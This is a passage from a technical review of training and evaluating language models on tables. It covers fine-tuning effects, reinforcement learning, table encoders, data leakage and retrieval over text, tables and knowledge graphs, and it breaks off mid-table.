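In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads the instruction and the table, and a training program checks how probable the model made the desired output. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gave "entailed" a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92, and at 0.9 it is only 0.11. The program then calculates the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with a small change in each of the model's weights, and adjusts every weight a little:

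```
new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient
```

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model's weights. If it is too low, the model learns little from the examples. If it is too high, training can damage other abilities that depend on the same weights, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

A model tuned on tables may get worse at table tasks that were not in its training, at reading tables serialised in a format it was not trained on, or at general skills such as following instructions. Its scores on the benchmark it trained on do not show these losses.

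### The same base models with four sets of training data

Early table-tuned models started from different base models. Table-GPT used GPT-3.5, TableLlama a variant of Llama 2, TableLLM the programming model CodeLlama, and TableBenchLLM several models including Llama 3.1. When one outperformed another, the cause could have been the training data, the base model or both.

Deng and colleagues separated the two by training the same three 7B base models, Mistral, OLMo and Phi 3 Small, on each project's data.

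| Training data | Examples used | What they contain |
|---|---|---|
| TableLlama | 107,000 of 2 million | Three existing benchmarks: FeTaQA (answers in full sentences), HiTab and TabFact |
| TableLLM | 80,500 | Real and synthetic questions, with explanations added to the answers |
| TableBenchLLM | 20,000 | Synthetic questions and other table tasks |
| Table-GPT | 66,000 | Synthetic tasks such as matching records, filling gaps and spotting errors |

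They tried eight learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁸, and all three models did best at 5 × 10⁻⁷. They give no scores for the other seven rates, so it is unclear how much the learning rate affected performance.

The amount of training data mattered less than the developers of table-trained models had assumed. A Mistral model trained on about 5% of TableLlama's examples scored 70.6% on HiTab, while the original TableLlama scored 64.7%. Training on 13,000 of Table-GPT's examples worked about as well as training on all 66,000.

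The base model mattered a lot. Mistral tuned on Table-GPT's data matched Table-GPT at deciding whether two records describe the same beer, a task included in that data. But on a task outside the data, naming the column that holds a given value, Table-GPT scored 71.3% and the tuned Mistral 25.3%. Li and colleagues had presented Table-GPT's good results on unseen tasks as a benefit of table tuning, but much of that ability probably came from its base model, GPT-3.5.

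### Better on one fact-checking test, worse on another

InfoTabs has the same task as TabFact but uses the summary boxes beside Wikipedia articles instead of ordinary Wikipedia tables. TableLlama's training data includes TabFact's training examples but none from InfoTabs. The next table shows accuracy in percent before and after training on TableLlama's data.

| Base model | TabFact before | TabFact after | InfoTabs before | InfoTabs after |
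|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 62.3 | 86.8 | 42.8 | 27.7 |
| OLMo | 38.2 | 83.8 | 21.4 | 15.0 |
| Phi | 65.3 | 86.2 | 62.3 | 54.3 |

All three models improved by more than 20 points on TabFact, the test they had trained for, and got worse on InfoTabs, a similar one. Deng and colleagues suspect that the models learned patterns that predict TabFact's verdicts instead of learning to check statements against a table. They point out that Table-GPT's data contains no fact-checking examples, yet training on it raised InfoTabs scores from 21.4% to 33.0% for OLMo and from 62.3% to 67.0% for Phi. Mistral's score fell from 42.8% to 35.8%. Tasks such as error detection may teach a more general kind of checking.

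The form of the answer could also produce the same drop. A reply counted as correct only if it contained the right verdict and no other. Mistral trained on TableLLM's data scored 11.9% on TabFact, which has two possible verdicts, so random guessing would score about 50%. Misreading tables can't explain a score that far below chance. The model must often have left out the expected word or mentioned both verdicts. The original TableLlama scored 2.85% on InfoTabs, which is also too low to be explained by misreading alone.

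The other possible cause is the format of the tables. In the TabFact training examples, vertical bars separated the cells and a marker separated the rows, while the InfoTabs tables were in HTML. Deng and colleagues tested the models trained on TableLlama's data twice on another benchmark, WikiTQ, first following TableLlama's own procedure and later with the tables in their original HTML. Mistral's score fell from 47.4% to 23.8% and OLMo's from 38.8% to 6.7%, while Phi's barely changed, from 47.7% to 46.3%. The two tests may have differed in other ways too, such as how answers were extracted from the replies, so the format may not explain all of the drop. But some of the apparent failure to generalise to a new task may be difficulty with a new table format.

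TableLLM's data helped more with questions about tables. Its training answers include explanations. For a question about how many works the writer Leyla Erbil published, the answer gives the number and explains that it comes from counting the entries in the "Name" column. Training on this data raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 44.1% on HiTab and from 66.9% to 75.0% on a set of maths problems with tables, though it was trained on neither. Deng and colleagues attribute these gains to the explanations. The same model scored 11.9% on TabFact, which suggests that learning to explain answers can also hurt a model on tasks that need a different kind of answer.

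Training on TableLlama's data raised Mistral's score on matching the columns of two tables from 42.9 to 70.0, which suggests some transfer between unlike tasks. But the same data lowered OLMo's score on that test from 35.7 to 7.1 and Phi's from 42.9 to 35.7, so the transfer may be specific to Mistral.

### Following instructions after table tuning

To measure general abilities, Deng and colleagues used IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as replying in JSON. They also used four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. These are the IFEval scores, in percent:

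| Training data | Mistral | OLMo | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 45.6 | 60.7 |
| TableLlama | 38.0 | 46.8 | 70.1 |
| TableLLM | 29.6 | 42.8 | 64.8 |
| TableBenchLLM | 31.8 | 45.2 | 63.3 |
| Table-GPT | 31.4 | 48.9 | 70.0 |

Mistral lost 21 to 29 points with every set of training data. OLMo hardly changed, and Phi improved every time. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, all twelve combinations of model and training data scored within 2 points of the untuned model.

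Part of the contrast between MMLU and IFEval comes from how they are scored. On the multiple-choice tests, the researchers took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, so the model never had to write a reply in a particular form. IFEval scores only what the model writes. A model can keep all its knowledge but develop a strong habit of answering in the style of its training examples, and that habit would show up only on IFEval.

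The results for Mistral fit the idea that table tuning overwrites the ability to follow instructions. However, the same examples at the same learning rate did no such damage to Phi, so the data alone can't be the cause. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the innate characteristics of the base models, but this doesn't explain it. A learning rate that preserves the ability in one model may damage it in another, and IFEval scores at several rates would show whether Mistral's loss was avoidable. The best tuned model on a task usually came from the base model that was best at it before tuning, so developers can test untuned models first and skip training the weaker ones.

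### Rewarding right answers

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce a given output. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and makes the correct ones more likely. *Table-R1* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using training questions from WikiTQ, HiTab, TabFact and FeTaQA.

For the supervised version, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers kept the 33,601 that reached the right answer. For the reinforcement learning version, the model answered each question 16 times. A program gave each attempt a reward, which was 1 or 0 for short answers and verdicts, and a measure of word overlap for longer text. Attempts in the required format earned extra reward. The training method then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

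```
advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards
```

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43 (ignoring the format reward). Each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. When all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

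The next table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results. The first six rows give accuracy in percent. ToTTo, which asks the model to describe highlighted cells, is scored by word overlap.

| Test | In training? | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFact | Yes | 72.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| WikiTQ | Yes | 54.8 | 81.9 | 79.8 |
| HiTab | Yes | 61.8 | 78.3 | 78.1 |
| InfoTabs | No | 78.6 | 88.8 | 83.7 |
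| PubHealthTab (health claims) | No | 70.7 | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| FinQA (financial reports) | No | 66.4 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| ToTTo | No | 16.0 | 14.1 | 19.8 |

This time, models trained on TabFact scored 5 to 10 points higher on InfoTabs. Llama also improved on InfoTabs with both methods. The results most likely differ from Deng and colleagues' because these models learned to reason step by step before giving a verdict, while TabFact's original examples contain only the verdict. That supports the explanation that answer-only training teaches a dataset's patterns. The two studies also used different base models and probably different versions of the InfoTabs test, since Qwen scored 78.6% before tuning and Mistral scored 42.8%.

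The supervised version's scores rose on most unfamiliar tests even though its learning rate was 10⁻⁵, 20 times the rate that worked best for Deng and colleagues. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the studies differed in other training settings, but a very low rate doesn't seem necessary for skills to transfer to new table tasks.

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised training. Their results support this for Qwen, where reinforcement learning did better on six of the nine tests not in training and never fell below the untuned model. The supervised version fell slightly below the untuned model on all three tests of writing about tables. For Llama, though, the supervised version did better on five of the nine. All 13 of their tests use tables, so it is unknown whether either method would have lowered these models' IFEval scores,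 as table tuning lowered Mistral's.

Reinforcement learning also did better than supervised training in *TeleTables*, a test on telecommunications documents. Untuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.4%. TableGPT2-7B, the same base model with supervised table training, scored 46.4%, and Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning version scored 73.0%. Neither tuned model had trained on telecommunications tables.

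Two other projects have almost the same name. One, *Table-R1* (2025), trains models to find the smallest region of the table that holds the answer before reasoning about it. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gained 14.36 points on average across three benchmarks. In the other, *Table-r1* (2025), small models answer by writing programs. *TableGPT-R1* (2025) also trains models to write and run code, and it divides the reinforcement learning into stages to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

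The models Wang and colleagues examined included TAMA, a table-tuned model that Naihao Deng and Rada Mihalcea presented in 2025 in companion work on learning rates. TAMA, TableGPT2 and the models from Yang and colleagues all did notably better than general models of the same size on tables with layered headers.

### Predicting a value that is not in the table

Developers also train models on tables to predict a category for a new row from labelled examples, as in the task Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude. The answer isn't in the prompt, so this measures statistical prediction and gives little evidence of whether a model can find a cell. The results still matter for table tuning because they show how easily a training gain can be misread.

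Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, re-examined Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on about four million web tables. They compared its accuracy on 165 datasets with a baseline of always guessing the most common category. Tabula-8B predicted which patients had a stroke with 94.9% accuracy, the same as guessing "no stroke" every time. On 65 of the datasets, it did no better than the baseline.

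Tabula-8B's good average came mostly from tasks that asked which quarter of the range a number, such as a share's closing price, fell into. It beat guessing by a median of 32.6 points on those tasks, against 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and −0.3 on questions with more categories. Many of the number tasks were easy because the prompt or the training data contained the answer or something close to it. The prompt for the closing price included the adjusted closing price, which is usually almost the same, and the training tables contained some of the prices the model had to predict. In a dataset on women's employment, all 753 test rows were in the training data with their answers. Eight of the ten datasets on which Tabula-8B did best had some leak of this kind.

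Gorla and Puduppully then trained the same Llama model on 50,000 general instructions with no tables, as a control. On the 119 datasets with ordinary categories, the original Llama scored 47.7%, the control 58.6% and Tabula-8B 63.5%. They emphasise that the control reaches 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy, but the original Llama already reaches 75%. The control's share of Tabula-8B's improvement over the original Llama is a better measure. That share was 69%, so about a third of the gain came from training on tables.

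Some of that third came from memorised answers, and leaving out five contaminated datasets cut it to 27%. For the tasks about quarters of a range, the researchers also gave the control some examples of that question format. The control then beat guessing by 6.7 points on the 14 datasets unrelated to finance, compared with 6.5 for Tabula-8B. The researchers looked for leaks only in the highest-scoring datasets, so they can't tell how much of the remaining 27% is real skill.

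Some studies of table training start from models that have not learned to follow general instructions. In these studies, a large gain over the model before table training may come mostly from learning to answer at all. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from models that had already learned to follow such instructions.

### Adding a table encoder to an unchanged model

Some developers keep the language model's weights fixed and train a separate network, an encoder, to turn the table's structure into a few extra vectors that the model receives along with the serialised table. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, TAMO, whose encoder represents each cell as a point and each row and column as a set of points. Shuffling the rows does not change these sets, so the encoder's output should not depend on the order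 of the rows.

Li, Ye and colleagues tested TAMO on Llama 2 7B and compared it mainly with prompt tuning. Prompt tuning also adds trained vectors to the input, but it uses the same ones for every table, so they carry no information about any particular table. On WikiTQ, Llama 2 scored 14.5% alone, 29.9% with prompt tuning and 37.1% with TAMO. Prompt tuning alone therefore achieved about two thirds of TAMO's gain, presumably by teaching the model what kind of answer to give, and the table encoder added the last 7 points. Across five datasets, TAMO scored 7 to 23 points higher than prompt tuning, an average relative improvement of 42.65%. When the researchers also fine-tuned all of Llama's weights, the encoder's average relative improvement fell to 9.71%.

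Even with the added vectors, TAMO still depended on order, as in the shuffling test of RoTA and TAMO described earlier. The researchers built StructQA, a set of questions that ask for things like the value in a given row and column. Shuffling its tables lowered TAMO's accuracy from 59.1% to 43.5%.

Training only an encoder and leaving the language model unchanged also led to overspecialisation. An encoder trained on FeTaQA, whose answers are full sentences, scored almost 0% on four benchmarks with short answers, where Llama 2 alone scored 8% to 21%. Encoders trained on short answers did worse than Llama 2 alone on FeTaQA. Transfer was better between similar tasks. An encoder trained on HiTab raised WikiTQ accuracy from 14.5% to 27.5%, compared with 37.1% for one trained on WikiTQ itself. Unlike the damage to Mistral, this loss is easy to undo, because removing the encoder restores the original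 model.

### What happens when the format changes

GRAB (Varriale, Cucumides and colleagues, 2026, *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering*) extends the idea to questions about several tables. Its encoder builds a graph of rows, columns and values in which equal values in a column share one node, so two rows with the same city are connected. The encoder also uses the question when producing its vectors. GRAB adds 91 million parameters to Qwen3-4B, whose weights stay the same.

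GRAB mainly helps a model find the right cells. The exact numbers are only in the text, and removing the text cut accuracy on StructQA from 84.8% to 10.1%. In a test of separate skills, adding GRAB raised the model's score for counting all the rows from 8.6 to 54.9, but its score for averaging a whole column stayed at 1.2. The graph stores how many rows share a value, which is nearly a count, but it sorts numbers into ranges, so it can't help with arithmetic on them.

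Varriale and colleagues measured how an unseen table format affects GRAB. They trained it on tables in each dataset's own format, then tested it with the same tables in Markdown or CSV. They also trained new versions on Markdown and on CSV. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Test | Own format | Markdown, unseen | Markdown, trained | CSV, unseen | CSV, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructQA | 84.8 | 67.5 | 87.4 | 45.7 | 85.5 |
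| HiTab | 74.5 | 73.7 | 72.4 | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| MultiHiertt (tables and text) | 21.6 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| MMQA (several tables) | 31.1 | 29.4 | 31.6 | 26.3 | 28.5 |

Switching to CSV lowered GRAB's StructQA score by 39 points, far more than the differences between formats that most studies have found in models not specifically trained on tables. Even so, GRAB always did better than Qwen3-4B alone, which scored only 20.7% on StructQA in CSV.

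Training on the new format recovered all of the loss on StructQA and about half of it on MultiHiertt. The remaining MultiHiertt gap of 3 to 4 points is probably real, since five training runs that differed only in their random starting point had a standard deviation of 0.34 there. On StructQA those runs ranged from 84.8% to 89.7%, so the small differences between the three trained versions could be due to chance. Oddly, on HiTab the version trained on Markdown scored slightly lower on Markdown than the version that had never trained on it.

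The graph is the same whatever format the text is in, and the language model's weights never changed, so the loss must come from how the two work together. The encoder learned to produce vectors that steer the model through one text format, and they steer it less well through another. A change as small as exporting files in CSV can therefore undo much of the benefit of training on tables, and a table-tuned system needs training examples of every format it will receive. The work on TAMO used a single format throughout, so its sensitivity to format is unknown.

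### Table-tuned models against general models

Yang and colleagues write that their 7-billion-parameter model matches or exceeds GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The reinforcement learning version of Qwen beat GPT-4.1 on three of the four benchmarks in its training data, including WikiTQ by 79.8% to 68.0%, but GPT-4.1 won seven of the nine others. The biggest margin among those seven was on FEVEROUS, another fact-checking test, where GPT-4.1 scored 87.7% and the tuned model 76.2%. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model with no special table training, scored 85.4% on WikiTQ, more than any of the tuned models.

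The comparison with GPT-5.4-mini in Varriale and colleagues' paper looks similar. GRAB beat it by 84.8% to 48.5% on StructQA but lost by 58.3% to 65.9% on WikiTQ. GRAB had trained separately on each benchmark, while GPT-5.4-mini had no examples showing the expected form of an answer. On ATIS, a set of questions about flights, only 2.3% of GPT-5.4-mini's answer tables matched the reference exactly, against 79.1% of GRAB's. When the tables were scored cell by cell, the gap narrowed, with GPT-5.4-mini at 36.3 and GRAB at 64.8. Much of GRAB's advantage on ATIS seems to come from having been trained on its conventions.

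Tuning also helps less as the base model improves. In *TeleTables*, untuned Qwen3-8B scored 89.6%, while TableGPT-R1 and STaR-8B, two table-tuned models built on it, scored 87.2% and 88.2%. If the test has 500 questions, which would fit the scores, the tuned models got 12 and 7 fewer right. Those differences are too small to prove that tuning did harm, but it clearly didn't help. The best general reasoning model scored 92.6%.

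In the available comparisons, current general models therefore do better than table-tuned ones on tables that neither has trained on. Those comparisons include few of the strongest models of 2026, which would probably widen the gap. A small tuned model can still be the better choice for an organisation that asks the same kinds of question about the same kinds of table every day, in a format that doesn't change, and wants to run the model cheaply on its own computers. For this use, the subject of the training data may matter as much as the tables in it. Training on telecommunications documents raised one general model's score in *TeleTables* from 49.4% to 65.0%, still 27.6 points below the best general model.

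## Questions whose evidence is spread over text, tables and graphs

Most of the tests described so far put the facts in the prompt and measure whether a model can use them. To answer a question about a company's files or Wikipedia, a system must first find the facts, which may be spread over an article, a table and a knowledge graph. This task is called multi-source question answering, and a wrong answer can come from a mistake made before the model reads anything.

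### One question in four steps

Yu, Jian and Chen (2025), in *TableRAG*, describe a question-answering system from Huawei and a set of questions for testing it. One example in their instructions to annotators asks who released the album that came first on the Billboard chart in 2013. The chart is a table, and its top album is *Artpop*. The record companies, Streamline and Interscope, appear only in the Wikipedia article about the album. A system has to get four things right to answer:

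- **Choosing the source.** The chart position is in a table and the release is in an article. A knowledge graph might also have it, as a triple such as (Artpop, record label, Interscope Records).
- **Retrieving the evidence.** The system has to find the 2013 chart among many others. The charts for 2012 and 2014 have the same columns and much of the same wording.
- **Reading it.** The model has to take the album from the top row of the table, and the companies from the right sentence of the article.
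- **Joining the facts.** The question doesn't name the album, so the system can't look up the article until it has read the table. It then has to recognise that the two names refer to the same thing. The annotators' instructions warn about names such as "Jordan", which could be a basketball player or a sports brand.

Suppose a system chooses the right sources for 90% of questions, finds the right table and article for 70% of those, reads both correctly for 90% of those, and joins them correctly for 85% of the rest. Its final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 48%. A perfect reader would raise that only to 54%, while perfect retrieval would raise it to 69%. A score of 48% therefore says little about how well the model reads tables. (The calculation ignores right answers that come from memory or luck.)

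Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, published figures that allow the same calculation with real data. They wrote 209 questions and collected 637 tables. Each question has one table that contains the answer and several "sibling" tables, made from the same source table, that look very similar but don't contain it. Qwen3-30B's F1 was 0.755 when it received only the right table and 0.014 when it received no table. The next table shows the results when a search model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, chose the tables.

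| Tables in the prompt | Right table among them | Expected F1 | Actual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 0.137 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 46.9% | 0.354 | 0.266 |
| 5 | 66.5% | 0.502 | 0.330 |

The expected F1 is 0.755 multiplied by the share of questions with the right table in the prompt. With one table in the prompt, the actual F1 almost exactly matches this, so nearly all of the loss comes from retrieval. With five tables, the actual F1 is much lower than expected. If the model scored zero whenever the right table was missing, its F1 when the table was present was about 0.50 instead of 0.755. The extra tables probably confused it, since many were siblings of the right one. Retrieval therefore affects reading too, because it determines what else is in the prompt.

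### Choosing the source

*mmRAG* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 5,124 questions from six existing collections. NQ and TriviaQA rely on text, while CWQ and WebQSP rely on Freebase, a large knowledge graph. OTT and TAT rely on tables with accompanying text, and TAT's questions are about financial reports. The researchers turned everything into text documents, writing out the triples around each Freebase entity, and cut the documents into 3.2 million pieces of up to 512 tokens. Language models then judged which pieces were relevant to each question.

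The researchers tested each search method by giving the three pieces it ranked highest to a language model, GLM-4-Plus. One method, BM25, ranks pieces by the words they share with the question. The table gives the model's scores in percent on the 1,286 test questions.

| Collection | Evidence | No search | BM25, all sources | BM25, right source only | Ideal search, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
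| NQ | Text | 27.8 | 23.8 | 26.6 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA | Text | 62.4 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 57.7 |
| OTT | Tables and text | 6.3 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 24.6 |
| TAT | Tables and text | 2.1 | 17.6 | 18.9 | 27.2 |
| CWQ | Graph | 25.1 | 41.6 | 52.1 | 59.2 |
| WebQSP | Graph | 24.2 | 25.6 | 38.7 | 44.4 |

Restricting the search to the right source raised scores by 10 to 13 points on the graph questions but by only 1 or 2 points on the table questions. The difference probably comes from how much the sources overlap. For 62% of CWQ questions and 69% of WebQSP questions, the NQ text also contained relevant information, so a search across all sources could easily return a related article instead of the triples. The financial tables overlap with almost nothing else, so a search for them rarely returns the wrong source.

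A real system has to guess which sources to search. Xu and colleagues tried asking GLM to rank the sources by how likely they were to contain the answer, and comparing each question with a description of each source. GLM's rankings identified the right sources more often when the system could search only one or two, but both methods led to much worse answers than choosing the sources perfectly would.

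### Reading once the evidence is there

The last column of the table gives the scores when the search always returns the pieces with the highest relevance labels. Scores are lowest on the two collections with tables, at 24.6% and 27.2%, but for several reasons to do with the design, this isn't enough to conclude that models read tables worse than text or triples.

The six collections differ in their questions and scoring. TAT questions require calculations, and OTT questions need facts from both a table and a passage. Three collections are scored by exact match and the other three by F1. On TriviaQA, GLM did better without any documents, so its score there partly measures memory.

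Some collections also had less complete evidence than others. An OTT question had on average 0.94 pieces labelled highly relevant, against 3.6 for CWQ and 5.7 for WebQSP. Even an ideal search can't find both halves of a two-part answer if only one piece contains something useful. The graph questions had an advantage because Xu and colleagues put the triples that lead to the answer at the start of each entity's document, which makes it likely that a single piece contains everything needed.

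One result comes closer to comparing formats. GLM scored higher when the ideal search could use only graph documents than when it could also use relevant text from other sources, with 64.4% against 59.2% on CWQ and 54.1% against 44.4% on WebQSP. This resembles the finding by Dai and colleagues that models answer better from triples than from documents, and it has the same weakness, because the reference answers come from the graph. The collections overlap in subject, but no question in the benchmark comes with the same facts in two forms.

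### How serialisation affects the search for tables

Serialisation also affects which tables are retrieved for the model, because most search systems work on text. An embedding model turns the question and each serialised table into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The system returns the tables whose vectors are closest to the question's. Writing the same table in another format can change its vector and so its place in the ranking. The usual measure is recall at 1, the share of questions for which the right table comes first.

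*Improving Robustness of Tabular Retrieval via Representational Stability* tested 17 ways of writing a table with four search models and three collections. On NQ-Tables, which has about 170,000 tables and 966 questions that people typed into a search engine, every model's recall was 0.24 to 0.26 higher with the best format than with the worst. MPNet's recall, for example, ranged from 0.01 to 0.28.

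Of the 17 versions, two shuffle the rows or columns, one transposes the table, and three add a formal description of the columns. Without these unusual versions, one model looks much steadier than another. The figures below are recall at 1 on NQ-Tables.

| Search model | CSV | Markdown | HTML | JSON | Shuffled columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

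Input length is one possible reason. MPNet accepts a few hundred tokens and BGE-M3 accepts thousands, so a wordy format such as HTML may push most of a table past MPNet's limit. Input length can't be the whole explanation, because MPNet's recall was 0.22 with XML, which also puts tags around every value.

Tian and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that retrieval is broadly stable across table formats. They tested six: CSV, HTML, Markdown, a mixture of formats, and two versions that turn each row into a sentence. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, recall at 1 was between 0.19 and 0.26 in all six. They attribute the failures to confusion between sibling tables. In one illustration, the question is which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. A table for the wrong period scores slightly higher than the right one, 0.89 against 0.88, apparently because it contains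 the value "14" days.

Both conclusions can be true, because the studies set different tasks. In NQ-Tables, the main difficulty is finding a table on the right subject among 170,000. With the sibling tables, the main difficulty is picking the exact table, because the subject is easy to find. Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked a table from the right group first for 76% to 86% of questions, but within the group it chose the right table about as often as a random pick would. If a group has about four similar tables, a format that helps the model find the right group 10 points more often raises recall by only about 2.5 points, so this test can hardly detect whether format affects finding the subject.

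The search model also matters. The stable result comes from Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a recent model with 4 billion parameters. Tian and colleagues ran the same test on a smaller model, Stella, and its recall ranged from 0.09 with HTML to 0.31 with sentences. The published scores fit a test of 70 questions, so Stella found the right table for 6 questions with HTML and 22 with sentences. Calling that broadly stable seems wrong. Qwen3-Embedding-4B found the right table for 13 to 18 questions, depending on the format, and that difference could easily be chance.

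Finally, individual results can change while the average stays steady. When Tian and colleagues switched Qwen3-Embedding-4B from the mixed format to another one, whether it ranked the right table first stayed the same for 76% to 87% of questions, but it ranked the same table first for only 39% to 59%. Most of the changes replaced one wrong table with another. These changes don't affect recall at 1, but a user would notice them.

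### Sentences against tables in search

The two sentence formats allow a paired comparison between tables and template prose, although it tests search models rather than models that answer questions. These are the recall at 1 results for four of the seven search models on all 209 questions.

| Search model | CSV | Markdown | HTML | One sentence per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
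| Jina v4 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Stella | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Four of the seven search models, all except the three Qwen3 models, found the right table most often when its rows were written as sentences. With sentences, Stella found the right table for 14 more of the 209 questions than with Markdown, and Jina for only 4 more than with HTML. Search models learn mainly from ordinary text, which may be why some do better with sentences. The newer Qwen3 models may have been trained on more tables.

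Changing how the system compares the question with the table led to a much larger improvement. An embedding model compresses each table into one vector without seeing the question. A reranker reads the question and one candidate table together and scores how well they match. When an 8-billion-parameter reranker reordered the first ten results, recall at 1 rose from 0.18 to 0.57. The reranker started from the same pretrained model as the embedding model and also reads tables as serialised text, so serialisation can't account for most of the embedding model's failures.

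The problem also occurs with real sibling tables. Tian and colleagues also tested 77 questions over 217 operational tables from a company that had split its data by period or department. Jina found the right group of tables for 95% of these questions but the right table for 14%.

Xu and colleagues found a related mismatch between relevance and usefulness when they trained the search model BGE on their questions. Its ranking scores got slightly worse, but GLM's average answer score rose from 27.6% to 34.5%. The ranking scores reward pieces that a language model judged relevant, which may not contain the answer. Canedo's finding that format mattered far less than whether the prompt contained the answer path also suggests prioritizing evidence that contains the answer.

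### Joining facts from tables and passages

Park, Kim and Han (2026) designed the questions in *SPARTA* to need a known number of joins. They start from a database, keep some of its tables and turn others into passages, so that no fact appears in both. For basketball, they use existing game reports whose contents were already available as tables. For films and hospital records, they generate the passages from templates. A language model then writes a nested database query over the complete data, and running the query gives the correct answer. Another model rewrites the query as a question, and graduate students check it.

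Older collections separate the sources less cleanly. Park and colleagues checked 100 questions from HybridQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables and linked passages, and found errors in 21. In 11 of those, the table and the passage contained the same fact, so the question could be answered from only one source.

The tests covered two systems, both using GPT-5. ODYSSEY turns the table and passages into a graph, which the model follows from fact to fact. HProPro writes a program and runs it. On HybridQA, their F1 scores were 69.5 and 70.5, respectively. On the new questions, they averaged 35.6 and 40.4 when given the right tables and passages. HProPro's average fell to 22.6 when it had to rely on a search system to find the evidence. HProPro therefore lost more in the steps after retrieval than in retrieval itself.

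Questions with longer chains of reasoning were much harder. Going from one nested level to three lowered F1 by 47% for HProPro and 50% for ODYSSEY, so each extra level kept a little over 70% of the score. Multiplying success rates would predict this drop for two more steps that each succeed about 70% of the time. Going from one condition to three at the same level lowered F1 less, by 25% and 28% respectively.

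Park and colleagues also compared questions that need only tables with questions that need tables and passages:

| System | Tables only (F1) | Tables and passages (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| ODYSSEY | 39.2 | 28.6 |
| HProPro | 45.2 | 16.3 |

They conclude that the systems have trouble with unstructured text, whereas the usual worry is about tables. But the two columns cover different questions, and the ones with passages also require a join between sources. HProPro's larger drop fits the earlier result of Zhang and colleagues, whose database systems also did much worse when some columns were turned into sentences. A program can filter and add up a column directly, but a model has to extract the values from a paragraph first.

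The film and hospital passages began as tables, so a researcher could test the effect of format fairly by asking the same question with those facts in either form, but Park and colleagues did not do this.

### Finding records that meet several conditions

*HETERQA* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 857 questions, each answered by a list of businesses from the review site Yelp. The questions combine conditions on table fields with one or two conditions from reviews, photos, locations or a knowledge graph. For example, a user might want a highly rated restaurant with a sea view within 2 km of a certain café. A business counts as correct only if it meets every condition, and an average of 2.3 businesses per question do.

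The best system, which combined BM25 with an embedding model and a reranker, returned 32.8% of the correct businesses in its first ten results. Self-RAG, a method in which a language model searches repeatedly and checks what it finds, tended to rank its first correct business slightly higher but found fewer correct businesses overall (25.8%). Self-RAG took 108 seconds per question, compared with less than 6 for the best system.

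The researchers then gave language models the first 30 results and asked them to select the correct ones. The best F1 was about 16%, which suggests that selection adds a substantial loss. Dividing 16% by 32.8% doesn't give the models' success rate at selection, because F1 also penalises wrong choices and the two figures cover lists of different lengths.

Su and colleagues report results by source only as gains from one method over another. Adding BM25 to the best embedding model raised recall by 13 points on questions with a photo condition, 12 on those with a review condition, 7 on those involving the graph and 5 on those involving locations. The gain was 3 points on questions combining locations and the graph, which they infer remain hard. Without the starting scores, these gains can't be used to rank the sources by difficulty.

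The benchmark also provides no evidence about reading triples, because the search systems looked through the table fields, reviews and photos but not the graph. A language model built the graph from Yelp reviews and short user tips, so much of its content also appears in text. The table fields overlap with the reviews as well. If a business has no entry for parking but its reviews mention a car park, Su and colleagues count it as having parking. They leave out businesses whose sources contradict each other.

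### Queries instead of reading

Yu and colleagues designed TableRAG so that the language model wouldn't have to calculate from a serialised table. Before receiving any questions, the system stores each table twice. It splits a Markdown copy into pieces and adds them to the same searchable collection as the text, and it puts the complete table in an ordinary database with a short description of its columns.

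The model splits a smaller question off the original and searches for it. If any of the top three results comes from a table, the model gets a description of the table's columns and writes an SQL query, which the database runs on all the rows. The model compares the query's result with the retrieved text, answers the smaller question, and moves on to the next, up to five times. It still reads text about the table, including the column names, some example values and the query's result, but it doesn't have to find and add up the cells itself.

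Their test set, which has the confusingly similar name HeteQA, contains 304 questions about Wikipedia tables with at least 20 rows and 7 columns. The comparison system puts the three best pieces of text or Markdown table, each up to 1,000 tokens long, into the prompt. The table shows accuracy in percent, as judged by Qwen2.5-72B, which is also the model in the last row.

| Model | One source, pieces in prompt | One source, TableRAG | Several sources, pieces in prompt | Several sources, TableRAG |
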